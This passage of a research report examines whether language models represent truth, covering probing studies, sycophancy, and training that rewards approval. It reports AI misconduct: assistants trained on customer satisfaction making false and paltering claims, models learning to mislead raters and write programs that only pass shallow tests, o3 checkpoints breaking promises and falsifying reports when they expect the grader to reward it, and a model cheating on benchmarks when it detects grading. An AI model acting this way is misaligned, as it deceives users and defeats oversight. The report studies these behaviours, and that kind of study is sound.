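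Later work partly solved the negation problem. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on such facts from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 they ranked false negated statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled both simple and negated statements. Some of the early failures may therefore have come from probing the wrong layers.

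Levinstein and Herrmann's more general objection still stands. Researchers can only train probes on statements whose truth is settled, and the true ones tend to be commonly believed, easy to verify online or accepted by scientists. A probe that detected any of these properties instead of truth would do just as well on the training data. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that earlier studies found as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. A model that encoded only this consistency would represent the knuckle-cracking myth as true if most of its training text repeated it.

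### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet before we call it a belief. These conditions concern the representation's role in the model, whereas Hofweber and colleagues ask what standard determines whether it is correct.

| Standard | Requirement | Why it isn't enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded values are mostly right where the model should know the answer | Other properties go with truth on any set of settled statements |
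| Coherence | A statement and its negation get opposite values, rewording changes nothing, and the method also works for "A and B" | "Most people believe this" is nearly as coherent |
| Uniformity | The same way of decoding works for cities, numbers and plants | A proxy for truth could be uniform too |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to choose its output | A deceiver relies on its beliefs as well |

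All four come in degrees. The case for accuracy is that true beliefs should help explain why models perform so well. Uniformity is useful because a representation that works the same way everywhere would let us find out what a model believes about questions we can't answer ourselves.

Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing whether a model uses a representation by changing it and watching what the model does. Suppose somebody going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers shift the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommends the newspaper, the model was probably using that representation. The test is hard to apply more widely because what a model does with a belief also depends on its goals, and nobody can fully explain how a language model arrives at its output.

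In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) report that researchers still disagree about whether language models have beliefs, and doubt that probes can settle the question. They argue that a model's activations could meet all four standards even if the model only accepted a claim without believing it, as a lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent and build the whole defence on that. To tell acceptance from belief, we would have to change the stakes and the evidence and see which of them the model responds to. Premise 2 doesn't depend on whether models have beliefs, since it requires only that the model represents the difference between true and false, but the question matters for calling a model honest.

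### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, ran the broadest of these tests of uniformity. They collected statements of five kinds:

- true by definition ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical, where the model judges whether an action is wrong

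They also built two sets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model multiple-choice science questions and recorded its answers. They then asked again while posing as an expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, who preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted it as a lie. In the matching honest case, the same expert preferred the model's original answer, and the model repeated it. Llama 3.3 70B switched on 8.5% of the questions, and less often when it had been confident.

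In the other set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues counted the true ones as lies.

Their main results are for the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one set | The same set | Above 0.95 |
| One of the five kinds of truth | The other four | High |
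| One of the five kinds of truth | Either set of lies | About 0.55 |
| "Dishonest person" statements | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |
| All sets together | Each set | About as good as the best separate probe |

Probes trained on the five kinds of truth also worked on some earlier tests of deception, such as one in which a model hides insider trading. But these probes, like those from earlier studies, were nearly useless on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the data could detect those lies, so the activations did contain the relevant information.

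Ying and colleagues conclude that a model has many truth directions, ranging from general to highly specific. To find general directions, they trained a probe on all the sets, removed its direction from the activations, trained another, and repeated this several times. The first direction alone was enough to classify 85% of the logical statements and 100% of the insider-trading cases correctly, with the other sets in between. They then removed the general directions and trained probes on one set at a time. Many of these probes still worked on their own set but did little better than chance on the others.

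The angle between a probe's direction and that of a probe trained on the target set also predicted how well the first probe would transfer. The ordinary angle predicted transfer only moderately ($R^2$ = 0.56, where 1 is perfect prediction), but an angle that gave more weight to the dimensions in which activations vary most predicted it almost exactly ($R^2$ = 0.98). The 70B model has 8,192 dimensions, but fewer than 100 account for most of the variation.

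Fine-tuning seems to make models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. In the base version of the 70B model, probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth (all but the ethical one) had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies, compared with 0.62 in the chat version. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the figure fell from 0.74 to 0.59. (These probes had different settings from those in the table, which may be why the chat figure is above 0.55.) Two Qwen models showed the same drop, but only with a more heavily constrained probe. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may explain why chat models flatter users more than base models do, but the evidence is correlational, and an AUROC of 0.74 was already weak. By contrast, *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found that honest and dishonest activations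 were easier to separate after training on wrong answers.

### One direction or a sum of several

A probe that works on every set need not have found one thing that the model represents in all of them. Suppose again that activations had only two numbers. The first separates true from false statements about cities, and the second separates honest from sycophantic answers:

| Case | Activation | Score from a probe trained on cities | Score from a probe trained on both |
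|---|---|---|---|
| True statement about a city | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| False statement about a city | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Honest answer to an expert | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Sycophantic answer to an expert | (0, −1) | 0 | −1 |

The probe trained on cities uses only the first number, so it gives every answer to an expert the same score, and so its AUROC there is 0.5. The probe trained on both sets adds the two numbers and is always right. This matches the pattern Ying and colleagues found, even though this imaginary model has no general representation of truth. They suggest that their general direction may be a sum of specific ones.

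A stricter test is to train on several datasets and test on one that was not in the mix, since a sum of unrelated directions would be no help there. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, did this with sets of questions paired with right and wrong answers. The transfer figures below are averages over a set of science questions, a set of common-sense questions and FEVER's claims from Wikipedia:

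| Model | Trained and tested on TruthfulQA | Trained on TruthfulQA, tested on the others | Trained on several sets, tested on one left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

After joint training, the probes transferred well to unseen question sets in the fine-tuned models. This is better evidence for a shared representation than the result from Ying and colleagues' joint probe, which was trained on examples of every kind in its test. But it comes from a narrower range of material, because all of these sets consist of factual or common-sense questions and claims. Cho and colleagues left out a fifth set, which has long passages and dialogue-like answers, because probes trained on TruthfulQA ranked its answers backwards.

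The three GPT-2 models gained almost nothing from joint training. They are the smallest models in the study and the only base models, so the study can't show whether their size or their lack of fine-tuning explains the result.

The "dishonest person" set gives another reason to doubt that there is a general direction for truth. Ying and colleagues label "Paris is in France" as honest when the user asks for a fact and as a lie when the model is playing a dishonest person. A probe that matches both labels can't be measuring whether the statement is true. It may be measuring something closer to whether the model is doing what the prompt calls for.

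### Truth or the expected answer

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied this ambiguity in a small game. The prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1, and then either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell the ally the truth and the rival the opposite. If the number is 1, the true answer is 1 whoever asks, but the expected answer is 1 for an ally and 0 for a rival.

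If a probe is trained only on conversations with allies, the true answer and the expected answer are the same in every example, so the training data don't determine which one the probe measures. Jayabahu trained such a probe on a Gemma 2 model that had learned through reinforcement learning to always lie to rivals. In conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC for the true number was 0.006 at the final layer, so it ranked nearly every pair backwards. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the true number.

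Good performance on the kind of conversation a probe was trained on is also a poor guide to how it will perform on other kinds. In another model, Jayabahu compared two probes that were both always right in conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

The game is simple, and since the prompt states the number, the better probe may only be reading a copy of the prompt. But the game shows that a low score doesn't prove that a model has stopped representing the truth, nor does a high score prove that a probe measures truth. The same ambiguity affects longer conversations. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes role-play and jailbreak dialogues that researchers replayed to a Gemma model. A direction that separated factual from non-factual answers kept working on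 general questions, but on questions about the topic of the conversation it began to mark factual answers as non-factual. Either the model now represented different claims as true, or the direction had always measured something like what the model would say in that context.

### Whether the model uses the direction

Premise 2 looks reasonably safe for plain factual statements, since probes can decode truth from many models and carry over between subjects. It is less safe if it means that one representation covers every kind of truth. Decoding truth from a model also doesn't show that the model uses that information.

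Cho and colleagues derived a truth direction from some TruthfulQA questions and added it to the activations of the fine-tuned Qwen2 7B while the model answered others. Steering towards truth lowered the error rate from 56% to 52%, and steering the other way raised it to 61%. Random directions changed the error rate by less than one percentage point. The effects were similar in size in five other fine-tuned models.

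Cho and colleagues also erased the direction, and probes then did no better than chance. This shows that the probes needed the direction, but not that the model does, because the study measured detection and not the model's answers.

Ying and colleagues tested general and specific directions on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 short factual questions, pairing each right answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They measured how steering changed the log ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong answer's. Specific directions raised the log ratio by 0.05 on average, which increases the ratio itself by about 5%. The general direction lowered the log ratio by 0.07, which reduces the ratio by about 7%. Steering mostly made the model more confident in answers it already had right, and did almost nothing on questions where it had favoured the wrong answer.

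The two experiments are compatible because Cho and colleagues took the direction that worked from a single dataset and tested it on the same kind of question. A general direction may be useful for monitoring a model but play no part in how the model chooses its answers. If so, the direction fails the fourth standard, and the model meets the guidance reading of "trying" only subject by subject, using a different representation for each.

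Steering has a much larger effect when the model only has to label a statement as true or false. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) added a truth direction to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on simple statements about cities, inventors and animals. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete reversal of the model's answers), the effects ranged from 0.61 to 0.92. But they took the direction from the last position before the model says "TRUE" or "FALSE". At that point the model is nearly always about to answer correctly, so the direction may partly be one for saying "TRUE".

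### Whether fine-tuning ties answers to it

Du and colleagues also found that the model's truth directions were very similar before and after fine-tuning. A probe trained on the base model classified statements about cities with 95.9% accuracy in the fine-tuned model, slightly better than a probe trained on the fine-tuned model itself (94.7%). The base model's direction also steered the fine-tuned model as well as the fine-tuned model's own direction did. Pre-training therefore seems to create the representation of simple factual truth. But the direction that makes a model refuse harmful requests changed a great deal. The drop that Ying and colleagues found concerns lies told to please a user, and none of Du and colleagues' statements were of that kind.

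If the representation hardly changes, fine-tuning might instead change how the model turns it into an answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this with 748 pairs of negated statements about geography, using six open models before and after fine-tuning. He compared what a probe could decode with how strongly each model leaned towards "True" when asked directly. All the figures are AUROCs, converted from a related measure that Laubrock reports:

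| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first four models, the activations contained information about whether a statement was true before fine-tuning, but the answers reflected it only afterward. The two Gemma base models rarely answered "True" or "False" at all, so their figures are less reliable. For Apertus and OLMo 2, Laubrock showed that supervised fine-tuning caused this change. He copied internal states from the fine-tuned model into the base model, at the tokens after the statement and halfway through the network, and this was enough to correct the base model's answers.

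Fine-tuning changed more than the last step. Laubrock trained probes on simple statements without negations and tested them on the negated ones. In the base models, the probes tended to score false statements above true ones, with AUROCs of 0.18 for OLMo 2 and 0.16 for Apertus. After fine-tuning, the AUROCs rose to 0.69 and 0.98. So the direction the base models shared across simple statements ignored the "not", and fine-tuning made it better at separating true statements from false ones.

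Fine-tuning did little to improve a base model's answers when they already reflected what the model represented. On affirmative statements about a wide range of facts, OLMo 2's answers had an AUROC of about 0.90 both before and after fine-tuning, close to the 0.94 of a probe on the base model, so the model was limited mainly by what it knew.

The result also seems to depend on what the fine-tuning data contain. Laubrock found thousands of requests to judge whether a statement was true in the supervised data for OLMo 2 and Apertus, but none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. On the second task, probes did well, but the models' answers got worse on average after fine-tuning.

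He then fine-tuned OLMo 2 on ordinary conversations, with and without 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of who had written a news text. Without the judgements, the model's answers were near chance. With them, the AUROC was nearly 1 on other news texts, about 0.94 on articles from a local newspaper and 0.84 on textbook summaries, but only 0.34 on short chat messages. The training had made the answers depend on features that mark AI-written news, and in chat messages the same features tended to indicate human writing. The experiment tested judgements of authorship rather than truth, but it shows how fine-tuning can connect a model's answers to a proxy that it already represents.

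A model's answers can also differ from its representations simply because its threshold for answering "yes" is in the wrong place. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model with 0.6 billion parameters that answered "yes" to every question, so it was right exactly half the time. Its preference for "yes" varied with the evidence but never fell low enough to produce a "no". Anyone who could see its answer probabilities could fix this by moving the threshold, without a probe. A bad threshold can't explain Apertus's AUROC of 0.27, though, because AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked.

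Probes also do not always do better than asking the model. For Qwen2 7B, Cho and colleagues compared a probe-like classifier with the model's own estimate of whether an answer was true. On three ordinary question sets both did well, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.97 for the classifier and 0.93 to 0.95 for the model's estimate. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions where a popular answer is wrong, the classifier reached 0.93 and the model's estimate 0.48, no better than chance.

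Fine-tuned models can also answer incorrectly when their activations encode the correct answer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) tested eight of them on 80 questions whose evidence contradicts common sense, such as a fictional world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In every model, a linear classifier applied to the activations identified the answer the evidence supported with at least 96.9% accuracy. The models' own yes-or-no answers matched the evidence only 35 to 52.5% of the time, and the gap remained even in the largest model, which has 72 billion parameters.

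## When truth and approval come apart

Fine-tuned models sometimes give a wrong answer even when a classifier can read the right one from their activations, so something besides truth also shapes what they say. Premise 3 holds that fine-tuning teaches a model the difference between true and false answers, not a proxy for it. The most worrying proxy is approval. A model may learn to give whatever answer its grader (anything that scores outputs, such as a person, a reward model or a script) will mark as good. Such a model behaves like one that tries to say true things, except where the grader prefers a false answer or can't tell which answer is true.

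### Traits that rise together

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, treats training as selection among patterns inside a model. The more a pattern leads to behaviour that gets it selected, the more common it becomes, and patterns that were more likely at the start have an advantage. When the grader is right, finding the truth and finding out what the grader wants lead to the same behaviour, so selection alone doesn't favour either.

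*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows how a trait can spread without any reward of its own. The experiment used a toy policy, a table of probabilities with no neural network, and a reward that depended only on a hidden measure of quality. A separate trait correlated with quality in some runs and against it in others. The trait rose where it went with quality and fell where it went against it, although the reward took no account of it. A formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, tracked the changes closely. In its simplest form, if $z$ is the trait and $w$ is the factor by which training multiplies the weight of each answer, then

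$$\text{change in average } z = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, z)}{\text{average } w}$$

A made-up example shows why this is a problem for premise 3. A model gives ten answers, some true and some false, some in a confident tone and some hesitant:

| | Confident | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|
| True | 5 | 1 |
| False | 1 | 3 |

Suppose ten answers start with equal weight, and six are true, six are confident, and five are both. If one round of training doubles the weight of every true answer, the total weight becomes 16, of which confident answers have 11. Their share rises from 60% to about 69%, even though the training didn't reward confidence. If training doubles the weight of every confident answer instead, the share of true answers rises by the same amount. A developer who sees accuracy go up by nine points can't tell from that alone whether the training rewarded truth or confidence.

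The difference appears after many rounds of training. Rewarding truth makes nearly all the answers true, but rewarding confidence makes accuracy level off at five in six, because the confident false answer gains as much as the confident true ones.

In the toy policy, a trait could not increase or decrease if no answer showed it, however much reward it would have earned. By the same logic, rewarding "I don't know" can't teach anything to a model that never produces that answer.

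### A shop assistant rewarded for pleasing customers

*Machine Bullshit* created conflicts between truth and approval. The researchers used 1,200 scenarios from a virtual shop, where customers see only each product's price and must ask an AI assistant about its features. Each product has eight features, such as whether a phone supports 5G, and the assistant has a table listing all or some of them. For the cheapest of three products, the researchers varied whether the table showed that the product had the feature the customer wanted, showed that it lacked the feature, or left the feature out. They chose the cheapest product because finding the feature at the lowest price would please the customer most, so an honest "no" would also disappoint most.

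They compared Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on customers' immediate satisfaction, and had another language model classify what the assistant claimed. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the results in percent were:

| What the table showed | Claimed the product had the feature (before → after) | Said it was unknown (before → after) | Said the product lacked it (before → after) |
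|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5 → 97.8 | 8.8 → 1.0 | 3.7 → 1.2 |
| Not listed | 20.9 → 84.5 | 62.3 → 9.7 | 16.8 → 5.8 |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8 → 67.9 | 26.3 → 6.3 | 61.9 → 25.8 |

The model's claim matched the table in 71% of cases before the training and 44% after it, counting the three situations equally. When the model told a customer that a product had the feature, this was true 73% of the time before the training and 39% after it.

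The table still had some influence. The trained model claimed the feature more often when the product had it (97.8%) than when it didn't (67.9%), but this gap had narrowed from 76 percentage points before training to 30 after. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

To test whether the model had lost track of the facts or had only stopped reporting them, the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions about the products and treated the probability it gave each answer as its belief. Training changed these beliefs far less than it changed the model's claims, and it increased positive claims most where the model gave them a low probability of being true. So for these products, training left premise 2 largely intact but weakened the link between what the model represented and what it said.

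Customers gave the top rating to more than 80% of the trained model's answers, 48% more than before. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common after training. Unverified claims increased by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and vague "weasel words" by 26.8%. The largest increase, 57.8%, was in paltering, which means saying something literally true in order to mislead. For example, an assistant palters when it tells a customer that a fund has had strong returns but leaves out its high risks.

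Paltering also became more harmful. The researchers estimated how much each kind of talk reduced the benefit customers got from their decisions. On their scale, the estimated loss from paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89, while the loss from unverified claims stayed about the same (0.58 before and 0.53 after). A program that checks claims one at a time, like the one Tian and colleagues used, would pass every sentence of a paltering answer, so a model could become worse at informing people even as it got better at producing true sentences.

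### The bullshit index

The same researchers turned Frankfurt's idea of indifference to truth into a number. For each of a set of statements, let $p$ be the model's belief that the statement is true, and let $y$ be 1 if the model claims it is true and 0 if it claims it is false. The bullshit index is

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, $\mu_0$ is its average belief in those it claims are false, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and $q$ is the share of statements it claims are true. $r$ is the ordinary correlation between belief and claim. The index is near 0 when claims depend closely on beliefs and near 1 when they hardly depend on them.

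Take four statements that a model believes with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it says yes to the first two and no to the others, the averages are 0.85 and 0.15, the standard deviation is 0.354, and $r$ is 0.7 / 0.354 × 0.5, or 0.99. The index is therefore 0.01. Other patterns of claims give:

| Claims, in order of belief | Correlation | Index | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, no, no | 0.99 | 0.01 | Says what it believes |
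| Yes, yes, yes, no | 0.65 | 0.35 | Says yes too easily |
| Yes, no, yes, no | 0.14 | 0.86 | Claims hardly depend on belief |
| No, no, yes, yes | −0.99 | 0.01 | Lies consistently |
| Yes, yes, yes, yes | – | Undefined | Always says yes |

A consistent liar gets the same index as an honest speaker, as Frankfurt's distinction requires, because both base their claims on what they believe. The correlation between belief and claim is positive for the honest speaker and negative for the liar.

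On the shopping data, the index rose by 0.285 after the training (95% interval 0.216 to 0.355), which is far too large a change to be noise. But the index is undefined if a model says yes to everything to please the user, because there are then no "false" claims to average. If the model says yes to almost everything, the index depends on very few answers. For example, if the only "no" in the second row were for the statement believed at 0.8 instead of the one believed at 0.1, the index would move from 0.35 to 0.51 and the correlation would turn negative. The trained assistant said yes in 83% of cases in the three-way test, so we should read its index together with the raw claim rates.

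The bullshit index also doesn't measure how sure a claim sounds. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a model that answers 50 trivia questions with 70% confidence, gets 35 right, and phrases every answer as plain fact. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but someone who trusts the wording will be wrong 30% of the time. Similarly, a model that assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3 to four claims, then asserts the first two and denies the others without hedging, has an index of zero.

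### How much the shop shows about other models

The experiment rewarded the model for pleasing customers, and its training marked many false answers as desired. It therefore shows that premise 1 failed in one artificial case, but gives little evidence about what a model learns from better data. The experiment also bears on premise 3, because the model could have responded to the reward by no longer representing which products had which features. Instead, it kept most of that information and gave answers that didn't match it. Representing the truth better won't protect a model against making a false claim if the reward favors that claim.

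A weaker objection is that the training experiments used only small models. The researchers also tested larger ones, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of AI assistant. Unverified claims rose by about 26% in those two models when the prompt gave the assistant a conflict of interest between the user and a company. But because the conflict was in the prompt, this doesn't show that approval training caused the tendency.

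The training also had smaller effects outside the shopping task. The four kinds of misleading talk rose by 8 to 10% on the 2,400 scenarios and by 4 to 10% on a set of political questions. These figures depend on a language model's judgement of what is empty or evasive. In the researchers' own checks, people hardly agreed with each other, with an agreement score between 0.03 and 0.18, where 1 is complete agreement, though the language model matched the human majority 70 to 90% of the time. The claim rates are more reliable because the table shows whether the product has the feature.

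DeVilling's stronger claim, that ordinary human feedback makes models indifferent to truth by design, goes too far. Raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, and in his view truth has no influence on the reward. But raters do notice some errors, especially when they can check an answer against a supplied text, as Ouyang and colleagues' raters could. How much truth influences the reward depends on how often raters can notice errors.

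### Raters who can't tell

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied this situation in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people a few minutes per item to judge a model's computer programs and its answers to questions about long passages. The judges wanted to know whether the answers were right, so this was a harder case for the approval hypothesis than the shop. The study compared the models before and after reinforcement learning, in which reward models stood in for human judgement.

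After the training, people approved a larger share of the answers, but the answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24.1 percentage points on the passages and 18.3 on the programs. Without being asked to, the trained models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests a human checker would run. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe that had worked on models with deliberately planted deception, but it did not work on these models.

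The models were small even by 2024 standards, and the raters had only a few minutes. But the result follows from the ten-answer example. If true answers and convincing answers overlap only partly, and raters can only see which are convincing, training rewards convincing answers, including false ones. More capable models make the problem worse in one respect, because their errors are harder to find.

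### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, after users complained that it praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI said the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

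OpenAI explained in a post in early May that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

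This resembles the shop, in that immediate satisfaction moved a model towards pleasing people, but it happened in a large commercial model that hundreds of millions of people used. It is less clear evidence about training, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no measurements of the model's accuracy. The complaints were also more about flattery and bad advice than false statements. OpenAI's explanation suggests that ordinary reward signals contain something that works against flattery, and that a modest change in the mix of signals was enough to overcome it.

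### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In each of these cases, training moved a model towards answers that pleased or convinced people, but the results didn't show why the model gave those answers. A model may produce the same flattery whether it flatters out of habit or works out what its grader wants. To separate these explanations, researchers need to change the model's beliefs about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

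Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, did this at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, together with OpenAI. They call a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. In their method:

1. The researchers write a large set of fake academic papers, news articles and textbooks that treat some claim about the grader as established fact.
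2. They fine-tune a copy of the model on these documents, so that it comes to believe the claim.
3. They fine-tune a second copy on matching documents that state the opposite.
4. They give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but capable models often recognize this as a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should follow the user because graders would reward that.

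The documents also have to set the grader against somebody else. If a model starts writing code in a certain style after learning that the grader likes it, the model may just assume that users like it too, or the documents may have put that style at the top of its mind. So one copy learns that the grader prefers a feature $f$ while the developer prefers its opposite, and the other copy learns the reverse. The measure is

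$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader prefers } f \;-\; \text{rate of } f \text{ when the developer prefers } f$$

If merely mentioning the feature caused the behaviour, both copies would change alike and the gap would be close to zero. A positive gap means the model follows the grader, and a negative gap means it follows the developer.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to flatter one party each: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each version's gaps favoured the party it had learned to flatter. They also tested another version, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. Its gap on one feature of coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

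They then applied the method to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. The run focused on capabilities, and these versions had received no safety training. On coding style, averaged over 14 programming tests, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference as reinforcement learning went on. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the developer, the gap in how much the models followed each one stayed fairly flat, so they had not simply become more obedient.

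Their most relevant test concerns honesty. The model explicitly promises a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, and then finds that it can't finish its programming task without the tool. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the share of runs, about 300 per condition, in which the model broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
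|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any documents, the late version broke its promise almost as often as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task. When it learned that the grader rewards honesty, it became honest. Højmark and colleagues also report that it often stated the choice explicitly in its reasoning and sometimes acknowledged the conflict with what its developers wanted. The pattern held in a second test, in which the model would suffer bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. That test is the most relevant to this report's question, because the model has to decide whether to write something false.

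On this evidence, the late version's honesty depended on what it believed would be rewarded. But OpenAI trains its models further before release, and the study doesn't show how much of this tendency survives. The trend was also stronger on some coding tests than on others.

The effect may not appear in every model trained this way. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on published versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and found no such effect. This doesn't contradict the o3 result, because it was a student project on a much smaller open model, and Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning to show the effect. It does suggest that this training makes models reward-seeking only under some conditions, which nobody has yet identified.

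A model may favor approval over truth when a situation looks like a test. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model cheated on benchmarks in many ways, but in ordinary conversation it refused to help with a terrorist plot, as the normal model does. The researchers could get it to misbehave there too by telling it that it would be graded and putting a visible grader in its environment. If truthfulness works the same way, a model could be honest in conversation but say whatever scores well when something looks like a test.

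### Why varied training may favour pursuing the grade

Developers usually try to remove a proxy by widening the training data until the proxy stops working. For example, adding the wombat question to a set of myths makes the rule "deny what sounds like a myth" fail. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may not work against reward-seeking, because a model that predicts the grader well gets the reward whichever answers the new examples favour, so training never penalises its strategy.

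More varied training might even encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis, that sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

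As a simplified illustration, suppose a model gets 100 training updates, divided equally among some number of environments. Each environment has a local trick that works only there, while a general strategy works in all of them. The general strategy starts with a thousandth of the weight of a local trick, and every success multiplies a strategy's weight by 1.1.

| Number of environments | Updates for each local trick | Updates for the general strategy | Final weight of the general strategy, relative to a local trick |
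|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 5.3 |

The general strategy never catches up with the local trick when there is only one environment, but with ten it ends up with more than five times the weight of any trick, because it gains from every update and each trick gains from only a tenth of them.

But other strategies besides reward-seeking also work in many environments, including doing arithmetic and working out what is true and saying it. The calculation explains why variety in the environments weeds out narrow tricks, such as a confident tone or a habit of denying things. It gives no reason to expect training to favour approval over truth, as long as the graders are right.

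Graders' mistakes can favor predicting the grader over telling the truth. If a grader is wrong in 5 of the 100 updates, a model that always gives the true answer misses 5 rewards that a perfect predictor of the grader would get. The predictor's weight then grows by an extra factor of 1.1 to the power of 5, or only about 1.6. Over 1,000 updates with the same error rate, the extra factor is about 117. Even a small share of errors therefore adds up during long training if the model can predict them. If the errors are random, the true answer is still the best guess at what the grader will accept.

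This also weakens the hope that mixing sources of labels would favour truth. A model that can tell which grader it faces can follow the single rule of producing what that grader rewards, without a separate rule for each source's errors. The single rule requires reasoning about the set-up of a task, such as how the test or its oversight works, and OpenAI researchers found that this kind of reasoning increased during capabilities training in o3 and newer models. Mixed labels still help against a model that can't identify its grader, or doesn't try to.

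Developers can also directly reward the behaviour they want. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI built realistic situations in fields such as health, science and education, and used reinforcement learning to reward truthfulness, fairness and other good traits. Scores improved on more than 80% of separate benchmarks. This is encouraging, and hard to explain if models learn only task-specific tricks. But it doesn't rule out approval-seeking, because the benchmarks are graded too, and a model that had learned to satisfy graders of good behaviour would also have improved.

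### A test that would separate the two

Even good scores on existing tests can't settle the question. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that in December 2026 the security company Gray Swan found cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 across 25 scenarios in which a model could exploit the scoring. Some other companies' models had rates above 10%. A low rate is good for users, but a model that recognised the test and knew that cheating would count against it would also have a low rate.

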